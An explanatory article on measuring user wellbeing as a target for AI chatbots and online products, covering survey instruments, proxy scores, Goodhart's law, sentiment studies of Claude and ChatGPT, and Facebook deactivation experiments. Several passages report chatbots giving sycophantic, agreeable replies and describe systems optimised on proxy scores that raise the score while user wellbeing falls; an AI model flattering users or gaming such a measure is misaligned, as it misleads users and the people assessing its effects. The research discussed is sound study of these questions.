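# Measuring user wellbeing as a target for AI systems and online products

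## What is measured, and what it means to optimise it

Measuring user wellbeing means finding out whether people's lives go better because they use a product. Technology companies and academic researchers have tried to do this for social networks, chatbots and other online services, and have similarly asked whether programming tools make people more productive. Some have also used the results to adjust the product, or proposed doing so.

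A user's wellbeing can improve by some measures and worsen by others. For example, a trainee accountant uses a chatbot every evening for three months to draft reports and talk over a long quarrel with her sister. She enjoys the conversations, goes to bed calmer and sends her reports out sooner. But she rates her life satisfaction 6 out of 10 in a survey, down from 7 in spring, and she has stopped phoning her sister. Whether she is better off for using the chatbot depends on which of these outcomes count as wellbeing, and on how her autumn would have gone without it.

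### Affect, life satisfaction and functioning

Researchers find out how well a person's life is going mostly by asking them. *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), the OECD's guidelines for national statistics offices, divides the subject into three components. Affect is how good or bad a person feels, typically at a particular moment. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life or some part of it, and surveys usually measure it by asking about life satisfaction. Eudaimonia is a person's sense that what they do is worthwhile and that they are competent, autonomous and still growing.

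Functioning overlaps heavily with eudaimonia but is broader. It includes relationships and things an observer can check, such as whether the trainee can still reconcile an account without help. It is the least standardised of the components. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (Docherty and Biega, 2022) cites a review that found 45 versions of eudaimonic wellbeing and 63 measures of it, so two studies of functioning may have little in common.

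The components of wellbeing can conflict. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an athlete whose training hurts but who is proud of the result, and a smoker who enjoys the cigarette but despises the habit. The trainee's evenings became calmer while their life rating fell, so affect and life satisfaction moved in opposite directions.

People can be much less satisfied with their lives than others and still feel about as good from day to day. *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews conducted in 2008 with 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region. The employees rated their life satisfaction at 7.11 out of 10 on average, and the unemployed at 4.58. The researchers also had everyone go through the previous day, activity by activity, and computed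 net affect, which is the average rating of positive feelings minus the average rating of negative ones, weighted by how long each activity took. The employees scored 4.23 and the unemployed 4.24.

Two effects cancelled out. The unemployed enjoyed nearly every activity less than the employees did, which alone would have lowered their score by 0.45 points. But they did not spend the day at work, which the employees rated at only 2.72, against 6.72 for socialising, and this different use of time raised their score by 0.46 points. On Sundays, when most employees were also free, the employees felt better than the unemployed. Knabe and colleagues suggest that unemployed people get used to their days while still wanting a job. Their survey compares employed and unemployed people rather than following anyone through job loss, and only about 15 per cent of the unemployed people they approached took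 part. A later analysis of nationally representative British data, *Time use, unemployment, and well-being*, also found that the unemployed had much lower life satisfaction, enjoyed most activities less, and spent more time on the enjoyable ones. A product that fills empty evenings pleasantly could plausibly also keep a user's daily affect steady while her life satisfaction falls.

### The instruments

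Experience sampling measures affect most directly. A phone or handheld device prompts people several times a day to record what they are doing and how they feel, so their answers depend little on memory. But the method is expensive and tiring, and Knabe and colleagues point out that the prompts interrupt the experience being measured and that people may not skip them at random. Someone in the middle of an argument, for example, is unlikely to stop to rate her mood.

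The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his collaborators developed the day reconstruction method, which produced the German figures, as a way round this. People divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each, which covers the whole waking day without interrupting it. The method is still slow. According to *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience*, the original version, which Kahneman's group gave to 909 working women in Texas, takes 45 to 75 minutes. It also makes the ratings depend on memory again. Early tests found broad agreement with experience sampling, but *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method* (Lucas, Wallsworth and colleagues, 2020) used both methods on the same moments and found that agreement varied considerably with the kind of analysis. Scores from both methods also depend on which feelings are listed, since people will rate the same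 afternoon lower for "ecstatic" than for "happy".

Unlike either of these methods, the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, asks people to judge their life as a whole. People mark how far they agree with each of five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life". *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* says that respondents probably construct this judgement when asked, using their current mood and whatever they remember. It is less certain how badly this distorts the scores. For instance, researchers had often reported that the weather affected life satisfaction, but a large study that the article cites found no effect of weather itself.

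The PERMA Profiler is a questionnaire that covers functioning as well as feeling, through positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Engagement here means absorption in an activity, not clicks or time spent in an app. The questionnaire would pick up the trainee's neglected relationship with their sister, which a mood rating would miss. But it doesn't specify how much accomplishment makes up for a given amount of loneliness. And because the answers are self-reported, a tool that makes people feel accomplished will raise the score whether or not they have accomplished anything.

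Most large surveys, and most companies, use a single rating. For most questions, the OECD recommends a scale from 0 to 10 with labels at the two ends, and for affect it recommends a recall period of a day or less. A single rating is easy to collect but noisy. People give higher answers by telephone than face to face, and a preceding question about income or politics can affect their answers, so the guidelines put wellbeing questions near the start and call for at least 2,000 respondents, ideally 5,000. People also use the scale differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 8, but the OECD still judges the data meaningful for policy. A thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply is also a single rating, but of the reply rather than the user's life.

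### Productivity

Productivity is valued output per unit of time or effort, so a report with errors doesn't count in full until someone fixes it. Suppose the trainee used to finish four sound reports in an eight-hour day and now finishes six with the chatbot, but two of the six contain errors that take a senior colleague three hours to fix. The firm gets six sound reports for eleven hours of work, a gain of about 9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if all six had been sound from the start.

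She may sincerely believe that she works 50% faster. A tool that removes the blank page and most of the typing makes work feel easier, and she can easily mistake that for speed. The hours she spends checking and rewording don't feel like part of the same task. Measuring output therefore requires counting finished work, with some check on quality, and including all the time spent until the work is usable.

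Ease also influences which tools people prefer. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that users often rate a model highly for reducing effort or making them feel capable, and that these ratings may be a poor measure of whether users' abilities grow or shrink. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who had early productivity gains from AI alongside a gradual loss of expertise.

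### From the outcome to the training signal

No company can observe wellbeing directly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of pleasure, which people can report but no instrument can measure. Any attempt to optimise a product for wellbeing therefore relies on a series of substitute measures, each of which can fail in its own way.

1. The outcome is the thing that matters, for instance that the trainee is competent and on good terms with her family. The error here is to choose the wrong outcome or only part of the right one. Financial welfare is fairly easy to measure, for example, but often fails to turn into life satisfaction.
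2. The questionnaire turns the outcome into a number. The error is poor validity: the answers reflect mood, question order or a wish to look well, and the outcome only partly.
3. A model predicts the questionnaire answer from text, clicks or usage logs, because few users will fill in a survey every day. The error is misprediction, above all when the model has learned which users are happy and its owners read it as a guide to what makes users happier.
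4. The decision or training signal puts the prediction to work. A company launches a feature because the predicted score rose, or trains a system to raise it. The error is to push the score up by routes that leave the outcome where it was, or harm it.

Errors accumulate at each step of measurement. If questionnaire answers correlate at 0.7 with the true outcome, the model's predictions correlate at 0.5 with the answers, and the two sets of errors are unrelated, then the predictions correlate at 0.35 with the outcome and account for about 12 per cent of the variance in it between people.

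Predictions of wellbeing are especially unreliable when they are based on usage logs. Docherty and Biega found that only two of the eight criteria in a standard questionnaire on internet addiction would leave a recognisable trace in engagement data: a need for ever more time online, and failed attempts to cut back. The platform cannot observe others, such as lying to family about internet use or risking a job because of it. The traces are also ambiguous, since a long gap followed by heavy use could mean a relapse or a trip with poor internet access. For official surveys, the OECD does not accept answers about a person's wellbeing even from someone in the same household, who has much more information than a model inferring it from clicks.

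The product can also bias users' answers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) simulates a recommender that repeatedly asks a user whether she wants more or less of a kind of content. Her past consumption biases her replies, which the recommender then follows. Her stated wishes can therefore drift away from what would satisfy her. The simulation is a toy model by the paper's own account, but anyone who surveys users about a habit-forming product faces the same feedback loop.

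### Better off than without the product

The fall in the trainee's rating from 7 to 6 while she used the chatbot does not show that the chatbot harmed her. Autumn may be her firm's busiest season, and without the evening conversations she might have answered 5. A product's effect on a person is the difference between how she fares with it and how she would have fared without it over the same period. Only one of these happens, and the one that doesn't is called the counterfactual.

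Comparing users with non-users does not show how a product affects wellbeing, because lonely people may take up a chatbot more often than others do. Random assignment can show the effect on groups. If chance decides who gets the product, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce is due to the product. The gap between approval and benefit can be wide. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain, found that 75 per cent of those who had discussed a personal matter with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes reported following its advice, which would have looked like a success in a survey of uptake alone, but that their wellbeing did not improve as a result.

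Trials use different scales, so researchers usually divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much scores typically vary between people. If life satisfaction has an SD of 2 points and the group with the product averages 0.2 points higher, the effect is 0.1 SD. That would move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile. A trial needs roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size at the conventional 5 per cent significance level. An average gain of 0.1 SD can mean a slight gain for everyone, or a full SD for one user in ten and nothing for the rest.

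### Research, guardrail, target

Researchers can use a wellbeing measure to study how a product affects people. In this use, nothing changes automatically when the score changes. If the measure is invalid, it produces a wrong finding, which other researchers can correct.

A wellbeing score can also serve as a guardrail metric, a quantity that must not worsen while the company tries to improve something else. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify handles guardrails in its randomised product tests. In the paper's example, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play, and podcast minutes are the guardrail. Both metrics measure engagement, but the same method can be applied to a survey score. The company sets a margin in advance and requires evidence that the guardrail has not fallen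 by more than that. This is stricter than only requiring that the test find no significant fall, because a small, noisy test can easily miss a real one. Suppose the margin for wellbeing is 0.05 SD and the confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.06 to +0.02 SD. The fall is not statistically significant, but the change fails because the interval includes falls larger than the margin.

The most demanding use of a wellbeing measure is as an optimisation target, the quantity that a system is tuned or trained to increase. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) called long-term wellbeing a major open problem for recommender systems, because designers would have to define it for the setting, measure it in a running product and optimise for results months or years away. Anderson and colleagues want to introduce this use in stages. They would use follow-up surveys for evaluation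 first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. The system would optimise for wellbeing in a mode that users choose, partly to answer the charge of paternalism.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or machines work to raise the measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives a numerical example. A recommender's true value is the sum of four qualities: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. The best arrangement gives each quality a value of 5, for a total of 20. But wellbeing is hard to measure, and the designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality. The true total rises at first, then falls. At the end, the two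 measured qualities are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. Compared with the best arrangement, the measured score is up from 10 to 14.1 and the true total is down from 20 to 14.1.

Adding wellbeing to the recommender's score would not prevent this decline if the designers left out any other quality. However, the decline depends on the fixed budget, which forces the four qualities to compete. If a product's revenue and its users' wellbeing rise together, optimising one need not reduce the other. Experiments can test whether they do for a given product.

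## Estimating happiness from words and usage logs

People's answers about their own wellbeing are hard to predict, even with a great deal of information about the person. *Machine Learning in the Prediction of Human Wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) tested how well survey data can predict these answers, using more than a million respondents in Germany, Britain and the United States.

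The researchers compared ordinary regression, which adds up a fixed contribution from each characteristic, with two methods built from decision trees. A tree splits the respondents repeatedly, for instance by health and then by income within each health group. Its prediction for each person is the average life satisfaction of their final group. A random forest averages 1,000 such trees, each grown on a different random draw of the data. Gradient boosting grows trees in sequence, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. The researchers fitted every model on 80 per cent of the respondents and scored it on the other 20 per cent, so that memorising the training data would not improve its score.

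Conventional models typically explain no more than 15 per cent of the variation in wellbeing between people. The tree-based methods beat regression on the same data, but *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning*, another version of the paper, calls the margin small in absolute terms. More information about each person helped far more than a more sophisticated method. The short list of variables included age, sex, income, health, marital status and working hours. When the researchers replaced it with nearly everything in the surveys, about 450 variables in the German and British data, the share of variation explained roughly doubled for both regression and trees, levelling off at around 30 per cent.

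That still leaves large errors for individuals. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points on the 0 to 10 scale, guessing the average for everyone will typically be off by 2 points, while a model that explains 30 per cent of the variation will typically be off by 1.7.

Some of the remaining variation is noise, because people give different answers when asked the same question twice. Oparina and colleagues estimate that their best models captured about half of the predictable variation. The other half presumably comes from things the surveys did not ask about or the researchers left out, such as mental health, which they excluded as too close to wellbeing itself. A person's writing might reveal some of these things, so 30 per cent is a ceiling for this kind of survey data but not necessarily for other kinds.

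Writing can be very informative when people are describing their wellbeing. Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Reports*, asked 608 people to describe their wellbeing in their own words and used a language model to predict their scores on standard rating scales from the descriptions. The predictions correlated with the scores at up to 0.85, about as high as the scales' own reliability. But these people had been asked about their wellbeing. A company that wants to avoid asking has only messages like those the trainee accountant sends her chatbot, which are about quarterly reports and her sister.

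### Counting happy words

The best-known early attempt was Facebook's index, which Adam Kramer, a researcher at the company, described in *An Unobtrusive Behavioral Model of "Gross National Happiness"* (2010). A program counted the positive and negative words in each day's status updates, using word lists from the software package Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count. The index was the day's share of positive words minus its share of negative words, with both put on a common scale. It looked plausible because it rose at weekends and jumped on national holidays. Users who were more satisfied with their lives also used somewhat more positive words.

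Wang, Kosinski and colleagues (2014) then tested the index in *Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?* They compared it over one year with the Satisfaction with Life Scale scores of Facebook users who took the questionnaire during that period. The index did not rise and fall with the scores, and the researchers concluded that it was not a valid measure of mood or wellbeing. Word counts can mislead on holidays, for example, because millions of people write "happy Thanksgiving" on the same day, including people who are unhappy.

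Usage logs did little better. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tried to predict a range of traits from the pages people liked on Facebook. Likes predicted sex and ethnicity with high accuracy, but the predictions of life satisfaction had a correlation of only 0.17 with people's own answers, explaining about 3 per cent of the variation.

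*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) used word counts to measure the outcome of an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the friends' posts that contained positive words from one group's news feeds, and some of those that contained negative words from another's. It hid a similar number of posts at random from control groups. People who saw fewer positive posts went on to use about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words and fewer negative ones.

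The public argument was mostly about consent, since Facebook had relied on its terms of use instead of asking users for permission. The journal later published an expression of concern. But it is also unclear what the experiment measured. The paper interprets the shift in words as a shift in emotion, but people also adjust their tone to those around them. Someone whose friends all seem to be having a bad week may decide not to post holiday photos without feeling any worse. Facebook did not ask users how they felt, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

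Estimates for whole regions have been more successful. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared wellbeing estimates from 1.53 billion tweets across 1,208 American counties with 1.73 million Gallup telephone interviews. Fixed word lists gave inconsistent results because people in different regions use the same words differently. Removing as few as three very common words from the lists noticeably improved the estimates. Models that learned from the survey data which words went with higher wellbeing did much better, and their county estimates correlated with Gallup's at up to 0.64. Averaging over thousands of people removes most of the individual noise, so a county's average is much easier to estimate than one resident's life satisfaction.

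Large language models draw on much more background knowledge than a word list does. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had several models predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from descriptions of them. The models reproduced the broad relationships with income and health. They were less accurate for countries with little coverage in their training data, and an experiment suggested that they relied on superficial similarities in wording. A company that used such a model for all its users would therefore make larger errors for some populations than for others.

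### What a correlation of 0.4 is good for

A simple equation shows when an imperfect estimate is usable:

score = a + b × wellbeing + error

The score is what the model computes from a user's text or logs. The constant a is how positive people's writing sounds for a given level of wellbeing. It depends on the setting, because people sound more cheerful in birthday greetings than in tax queries. The slope b is how much the score rises when wellbeing rises. The error is everything else that makes users' scores differ.

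If wellbeing and the score both have a standard deviation of 1 and b is 0.4, the score has a correlation of 0.4 with wellbeing. It then explains 16 per cent of the variation in wellbeing, about as much as a conventional model with good survey data does.

The score is a poor guide to one person's happiness. If average life satisfaction is 7 with an SD of 2, the best guess for a user whose score is 1 SD above average is 7.8, but the 95 per cent range runs from about 4.2 to the top of the scale. Given two users at random, the one with the higher score is the happier about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If the company offers help to the tenth of users with the lowest scores, only about 27 per cent of them will be among the least happy tenth.

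The score is more useful for comparing averages over large groups, provided that a and b are the same in both groups. For example, a company might give a random half of its users a cheaper subscription and leave the chatbot unchanged. If the saving raises wellbeing by 0.1 SD, the average score rises by 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04. With 10,000 users in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.014, so the company can detect the rise and divide it by 0.4 to recover the true effect. For the usual 80 per cent chance of detection, the test needs about 9,800 people per group, compared with 1,570 for a direct survey, but a company with millions of users can easily supply them.

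The method breaks down when the company changes the chatbot itself. A change in the product can then move the average score by two routes:

change in score = change in a + b × change in wellbeing

Suppose a new version is warmer and chattier, and users start writing the same way. Their writing scores 0.10 higher for positivity at any given level of wellbeing. They also see less of their friends, and their wellbeing falls by 0.1 SD, which lowers the score by 0.04. The average score therefore rises by 0.06. A company that still divides the change in score by 0.4 to estimate the change in wellbeing will wrongly conclude that it has raised wellbeing by 0.15 SD.

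More data only makes the company more confident in the wrong answer. With a million users in each group, the false gain is more than 40 times its standard error. Random assignment can show that the new version raised the score, but not whether it did so by making users happier.

The slope can change too. If a new version steers unhappy users away from writing about their distress, b might fall from 0.4 to 0.2. The expected score of a user 2 SD below average in wellbeing would then rise from −0.8 to −0.4 without her feeling any better. The unhappiest users, whom the company most needs to find, would seem to improve most.

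The remedy is to survey a random sample of users of both versions. If the survey and the score show different effects, the way users write has changed. But a survey large enough to check the score can also measure the effect on wellbeing directly, at least for the population as a whole. The score adds more frequent and detailed estimates between surveys, as long as the relationship between writing and wellbeing holds. Training a system to raise the score would tend to weaken that relationship, by Goodhart's law.

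### Sentiment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, published an analysis of this kind in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). An automated tool, then called Clio and now called Anthropic Insights, analysed an initial set of about 4.5 million conversations in a way designed to protect users' privacy. According to eWeek's *Emotional AI?*, it classified 2.9 per cent of the conversations, or 131,484, as affective, meaning that people had come for coaching, counselling, companionship or relationship advice.

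Claude then rated the sentiment of users' messages on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, which the researchers converted to numbers from −1 to +1. For each conversation with at least six user messages, they compared the first three with the last three. On average, users' language became slightly more positive.

The appendix that Anthropic published with the study describes checks on the classifier, including a test on film reviews. Reviews are a convenient way to test whether the model can tell approving text from disapproving text, because the reviewer's own verdict supplies the correct answer. But a reviewer is trying to tell strangers what she thinks, while someone writing to a chatbot may play down or exaggerate how bad she feels, or spend ten messages on the wording of an email. The film reviews don't test how wording relates to mood, so a classifier could classify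 every message correctly and still reveal little about how the writer feels.

Even a real improvement in mood during a conversation would be weak evidence that the conversation helped. People tend to seek support when they feel worse than usual, and most bad moods lift somewhat over the next hour anyway. By convention, conversations also open with the problem and often close with thanks, and "thank you, that really helps" counts as positive whether or not the advice turns out to be good. People who found the replies useless may have left before their sixth message and so been excluded from the comparison.

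The study measured change within conversations, which can be positive every time even as a person's life gets worse. Suppose that in the first week the trainee's messages begin each conversation at −0.1 and end at +0.1, and twelve weeks later they begin at −0.5 and end at −0.3. The average gain per conversation is still 0.2, but her level has dropped by 0.4. To see the drop, the researchers would need to follow the same user from week to week and, preferably, ask her how she was at times when she had not just been talking to the chatbot.

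eWeek reports that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10 per cent of the affective conversations. Agreement could calm people down, but it could also make their messages more pleasant while leaving a bad plan in place. Anthropic cautioned that it had analysed the language people used, not lasting psychological states.

### OpenAI's logs and surveys

Unlike the Claude analysis, a study OpenAI published in March 2025 included targeted surveys of some users. OpenAI combined these with an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. Language models answered set questions about the conversations, such as whether the user seemed lonely or dependent on the chatbot, and no employee read the text.

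The great majority of conversations showed no emotional engagement, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those that did. Heavy users of voice mode were more likely than others to say they considered ChatGPT a friend.

Rare signs are difficult for any classifier. Suppose that 1 per cent of conversations show loneliness, and that a classifier catches 90 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. In 10,000 conversations it will flag 90 correctly and 495 by mistake, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged conversations will show loneliness. Comparisons between large groups of users can still be useful if false alarms are equally common in each group, but one group may have more of them, for example because it writes more fiction.

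Joining surveys to logs lets researchers check whether a pattern in the text corresponds to anything users report, and so estimate b in the equation. But OpenAI's surveys mainly covered users' feelings towards ChatGPT, and someone can be fond of a chatbot whether her life is going well or badly. People who agree to a survey inside an app may also differ from those who dismiss it. To study cause and effect, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial alongside the log study, with nearly 1,000 participants over four weeks.

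### Anthropic's panel of Claude users

*Wellbeing and AI use*, which Anthropic published on 2 December 2026, linked users' answers about their lives to usage data from their personal accounts. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. It also had a version of Claude interview the participants.

The survey covered people's life satisfaction, sense of their capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships. El Comercio's *El impacto de la IA en nuestro bienestar no depende del tiempo* traces the last three to self-determination theory, the psychological theory that people need to feel competent, autonomous and connected to others. About 70 per cent said in March that their lives were going well or very well. Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) notes that this is close to figures for the American and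 world populations, though the questions and scales differed.

The amount of use had almost no relationship with wellbeing. In Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, time spent on Claude.ai, active days, number of conversations and time since joining did not correlate appreciably with any of the four wellbeing measures. The heaviest 5 per cent and 1 per cent of users did not report clearly lower wellbeing, although these groups were small. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, those who used it more were slightly more satisfied with their lives. Income could explain this, since people who earn more can more easily afford heavy use.

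If hours of use don't correlate with life satisfaction, a company can't use logged hours to estimate how satisfied users are with their lives. It also can't treat rising use as a sign that their wellbeing is improving or declining.

The kind of use was a little more informative. People who rated their own capabilities highly used Claude more for work and more often handed it whole tasks. They were also less hostile to it and received fewer sycophantic replies. Men with a larger share of conversations seeking emotional support tended to rate their capabilities lower. There was no clear pattern among women, but the difference between men and women was not statistically significant.

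The strongest associations came from another set of survey questions, about whether people used AI deliberately and felt in control of their use. Huxiu gives the correlations of this "intentionality" score as 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capabilities and 0.17 with life satisfaction. The correlation with life satisfaction corresponds to about 3 per cent of the variation, as with Facebook likes. Some people also give high ratings to everything, which makes any two sets of ratings correlate. When the researchers allowed for this, the associations with capabilities and life satisfaction weakened more than those with self-knowledge and relationships. The association with self-knowledge may arise because people who know themselves well are more deliberate about most things, including their use of chatbots.

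#### The fall in capabilities

Between March and September, life satisfaction, self-knowledge and relationships did not change significantly. The average capabilities score fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among participants aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27 points, three times the overall drop.

The largest drop, 0.12 points, was on the statement about gaining new skills and knowledge. Anthropic suggests that people may have felt they were improving more slowly rather than getting worse. The drop did not correspond to greater use of Claude in the logs. Anews reports that people who increased their use felt, if anything, slightly more capable, though this result was not statistically significant after the study's broadest correction. September is also when many young people start a course or a job, which can make them feel less capable.

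The interviews raise a doubt about the measure. Of 535 people interviewed about their skills, 80 per cent said that they had improved or gained a skill, and 15 per cent said that one had deteriorated. Deterioration was reported by 25 per cent of those aged 18 to 24, against 7 per cent of those aged 45 and over. Yet people who reported deterioration did not rate their overall capabilities significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests that people may have begun to count what they can do with AI among their own capabilities. Of the descriptions of newly gained skills, 69 per cent involved reliance on AI.

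If that explanation is right, a capabilities questionnaire will miss some of the loss it is supposed to detect. A programmer who can no longer write a function unaided but now ships more software may rate himself as highly as ever. The study did not test what people could do without the tool.

#### What the panel cannot settle

Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists the limits the researchers acknowledged. The study was observational and had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude. Anthropic wrote the questions itself and had not validated them as scales. Participants were paid volunteers, and heavy users and paying subscribers were over-represented. Only 28 per cent completed the second survey, and people who had cut their use of Claude dropped out more often than others.

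This selective drop-out could bias the result in either direction. If some people cut back on Claude because they felt it was eroding their skills, and then ignored the second survey, the true fall in capabilities was larger than 0.09 points. If they cut back because they had become confident enough to manage without it, the true fall was smaller.

Claude also changed between the surveys. According to Huxiu, the share of conversations with markedly sycophantic replies fell from 8 per cent in spring to 1 per cent in September for women, and from 2.6 to 0.5 per cent for men. Less praise from a chatbot could make people feel a little less capable even if their abilities hadn't changed. The panel didn't test this, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate such an effect from a real decline in ability.

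A lack of correlation between use and wellbeing is also ambiguous. If heavier use helps half the users and harms the other half equally, the correlation will be zero, and Anthropic points out that its averages may hide such differences. The correlation can also vanish when a harmful product attracts people who were already doing well. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness, even though most participants used AI mainly to get things done. Anthropic studied a different chatbot, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but a panel made up only of users could easily miss this kind of effect.

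Anthropic is preparing another study of young people that will include some who don't use Claude. It is also testing whether a feature that lets users tell Claude how they want to interact with it makes their use more deliberate.

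## Experiments in which people gave up Facebook and Instagram

The most direct way to find out whether people are happier with a product than without it is to pay a random group of users to give it up and compare them with users who keep using it. A panel of current users has no such comparison group. Economists used this method on Facebook and Instagram, with far more people, before Zhao and colleagues used it on AI assistants.

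### How the experiments work

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited American Facebook users in autumn 2018. The advertisements offered $30 for a study of internet browsing and did not mention giving up Facebook. Participants answered a questionnaire about their lives and then named the smallest payment they would accept to stay off Facebook for four weeks.

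A computer then made each person an offer. Anyone whose offer was higher than the price they had named had to deactivate their account and received the full offer. Everyone else kept using Facebook. Naming a false price could only hurt the participant, because it did not change the offer. For example, someone who would stay off for $60 but asks for $120 misses out on a $102 offer.

The offers also divided people at random. About a third of participants were offered $102, and nearly all the others were offered nothing. The researchers chose $102 because a pilot had suggested that many people would ask for exactly $100. They then compared only people who had asked for less than $102 and so were willing to leave at that price. Of these, 580 were randomly assigned the $102 offer and 1,081 were not.

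The researchers used a program to check about four times a day whether the leavers' public profiles were still active. Their accounts were deactivated in 90 per cent of checks, compared with 2 per cent for the control group. Anyone who logged back in still counted as a leaver, because dropping them would have made the groups different again. To allow for imperfect compliance, the researchers instead divided the difference between the groups by 0.88 (90 per cent minus 2 per cent), so a raw difference of 0.08 SD would become about 0.09 SD. After four weeks both groups answered the wellbeing questions again, and fewer than 2 per cent did not finish.

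### Small gains in wellbeing

Leaving Facebook raised an overall index of wellbeing by 0.09 SD. Life satisfaction rose by 0.12 SD and happiness by 0.08 SD, and anxiety and depression fell by about as much. The gain in happiness was 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Experience sampling by daily text message showed gains of only 0.01 to 0.06 SD, which could have been due to chance. The evidence that people looked back on a better month is therefore stronger than the evidence that they felt better from moment to moment.

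Leaving also had a cost. People who left knew less about the news, by 0.19 SD, although their political views became less polarised.

The experiment also showed that correlations can overstate Facebook's effect on wellbeing. Heavier Facebook users had lower wellbeing at the start, and treating that relationship as an effect of Facebook would have given an estimate of about 0.23 SD, well over twice the experimental result.

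Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues later ran a much larger study before the 2020 presidential election, published as *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). They worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to recruit 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week. They randomly assigned 27 per cent of these users to stay off for six weeks and the rest to stay off for only the first week, so the study measured the effect of five additional weeks. Some of the authors were Meta employees, but the academics, whom Meta did not pay, had the final say over the analysis and the text.

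Staying off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations (SD). Staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, but this gain was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Either effect would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in a large review improved wellbeing by 0.27 SD.

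Seven earlier experiments had found an average gain of 0.11 SD, with estimates ranging from 0.02 to 0.47. The highest estimate came from an experiment with only 140 people. The 2020 estimates also show gains, which are smaller but much more precisely measured.

### What people did with the time

In the 2018 experiment, people who gave up Facebook reported gaining about an hour a day. They said they spent more time watching television alone, on other solitary offline activities, and with friends and family, and less time on other social media.

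In the 2020 study, more than a quarter of the participants let the researchers record their phone use, so the study did not have to rely on people's memories. Leaving Facebook cut use of its app by 37 minutes a day but total phone use by only 9 minutes, so about three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps.

Self-reports may explain part of the difference between the studies, but so may the pandemic in 2020. In 2018, the researchers also warned people that logging into other apps with their Facebook details would reactivate their accounts, which may have discouraged them from using those apps.

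The Instagram study mostly compared Instagram with other phone apps, such as TikTok and YouTube, rather than with offline activities. A small effect could therefore mean that Instagram does little harm, or that its substitutes do similar harm. An experiment that removes a whole product also can't show which part of it is responsible for any effect, such as the way Facebook ranks its feed.

### Why use is poor evidence of benefit

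People wanted a lot of money to give up Facebook, even though it seemed to make them slightly less happy. In the 2018 experiment, the median price they asked for four weeks without it was $100 and the mean was $180. About 80 per cent of those who gave it up said the break had been good for them. But after a month away, the price they asked for another four weeks fell by at most 14 per cent.

Allcott and colleagues leave open whether the prices or the wellbeing answers are the better guide. Facebook may give people things they value that a happiness questionnaire misses, including news and contact with distant friends. But people's stated prices are easy to influence, and habit and poor self-control could make people use a product more than they themselves think best.

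In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to separate habit from poor self-control. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers assigned two treatments independently of each other.

The first treatment tested whether the apps were habit-forming by paying people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. If past use did not affect present use, people would have returned to their old level immediately. Some may also have learned that they preferred using the apps less, which is hard to distinguish from a weaker habit.

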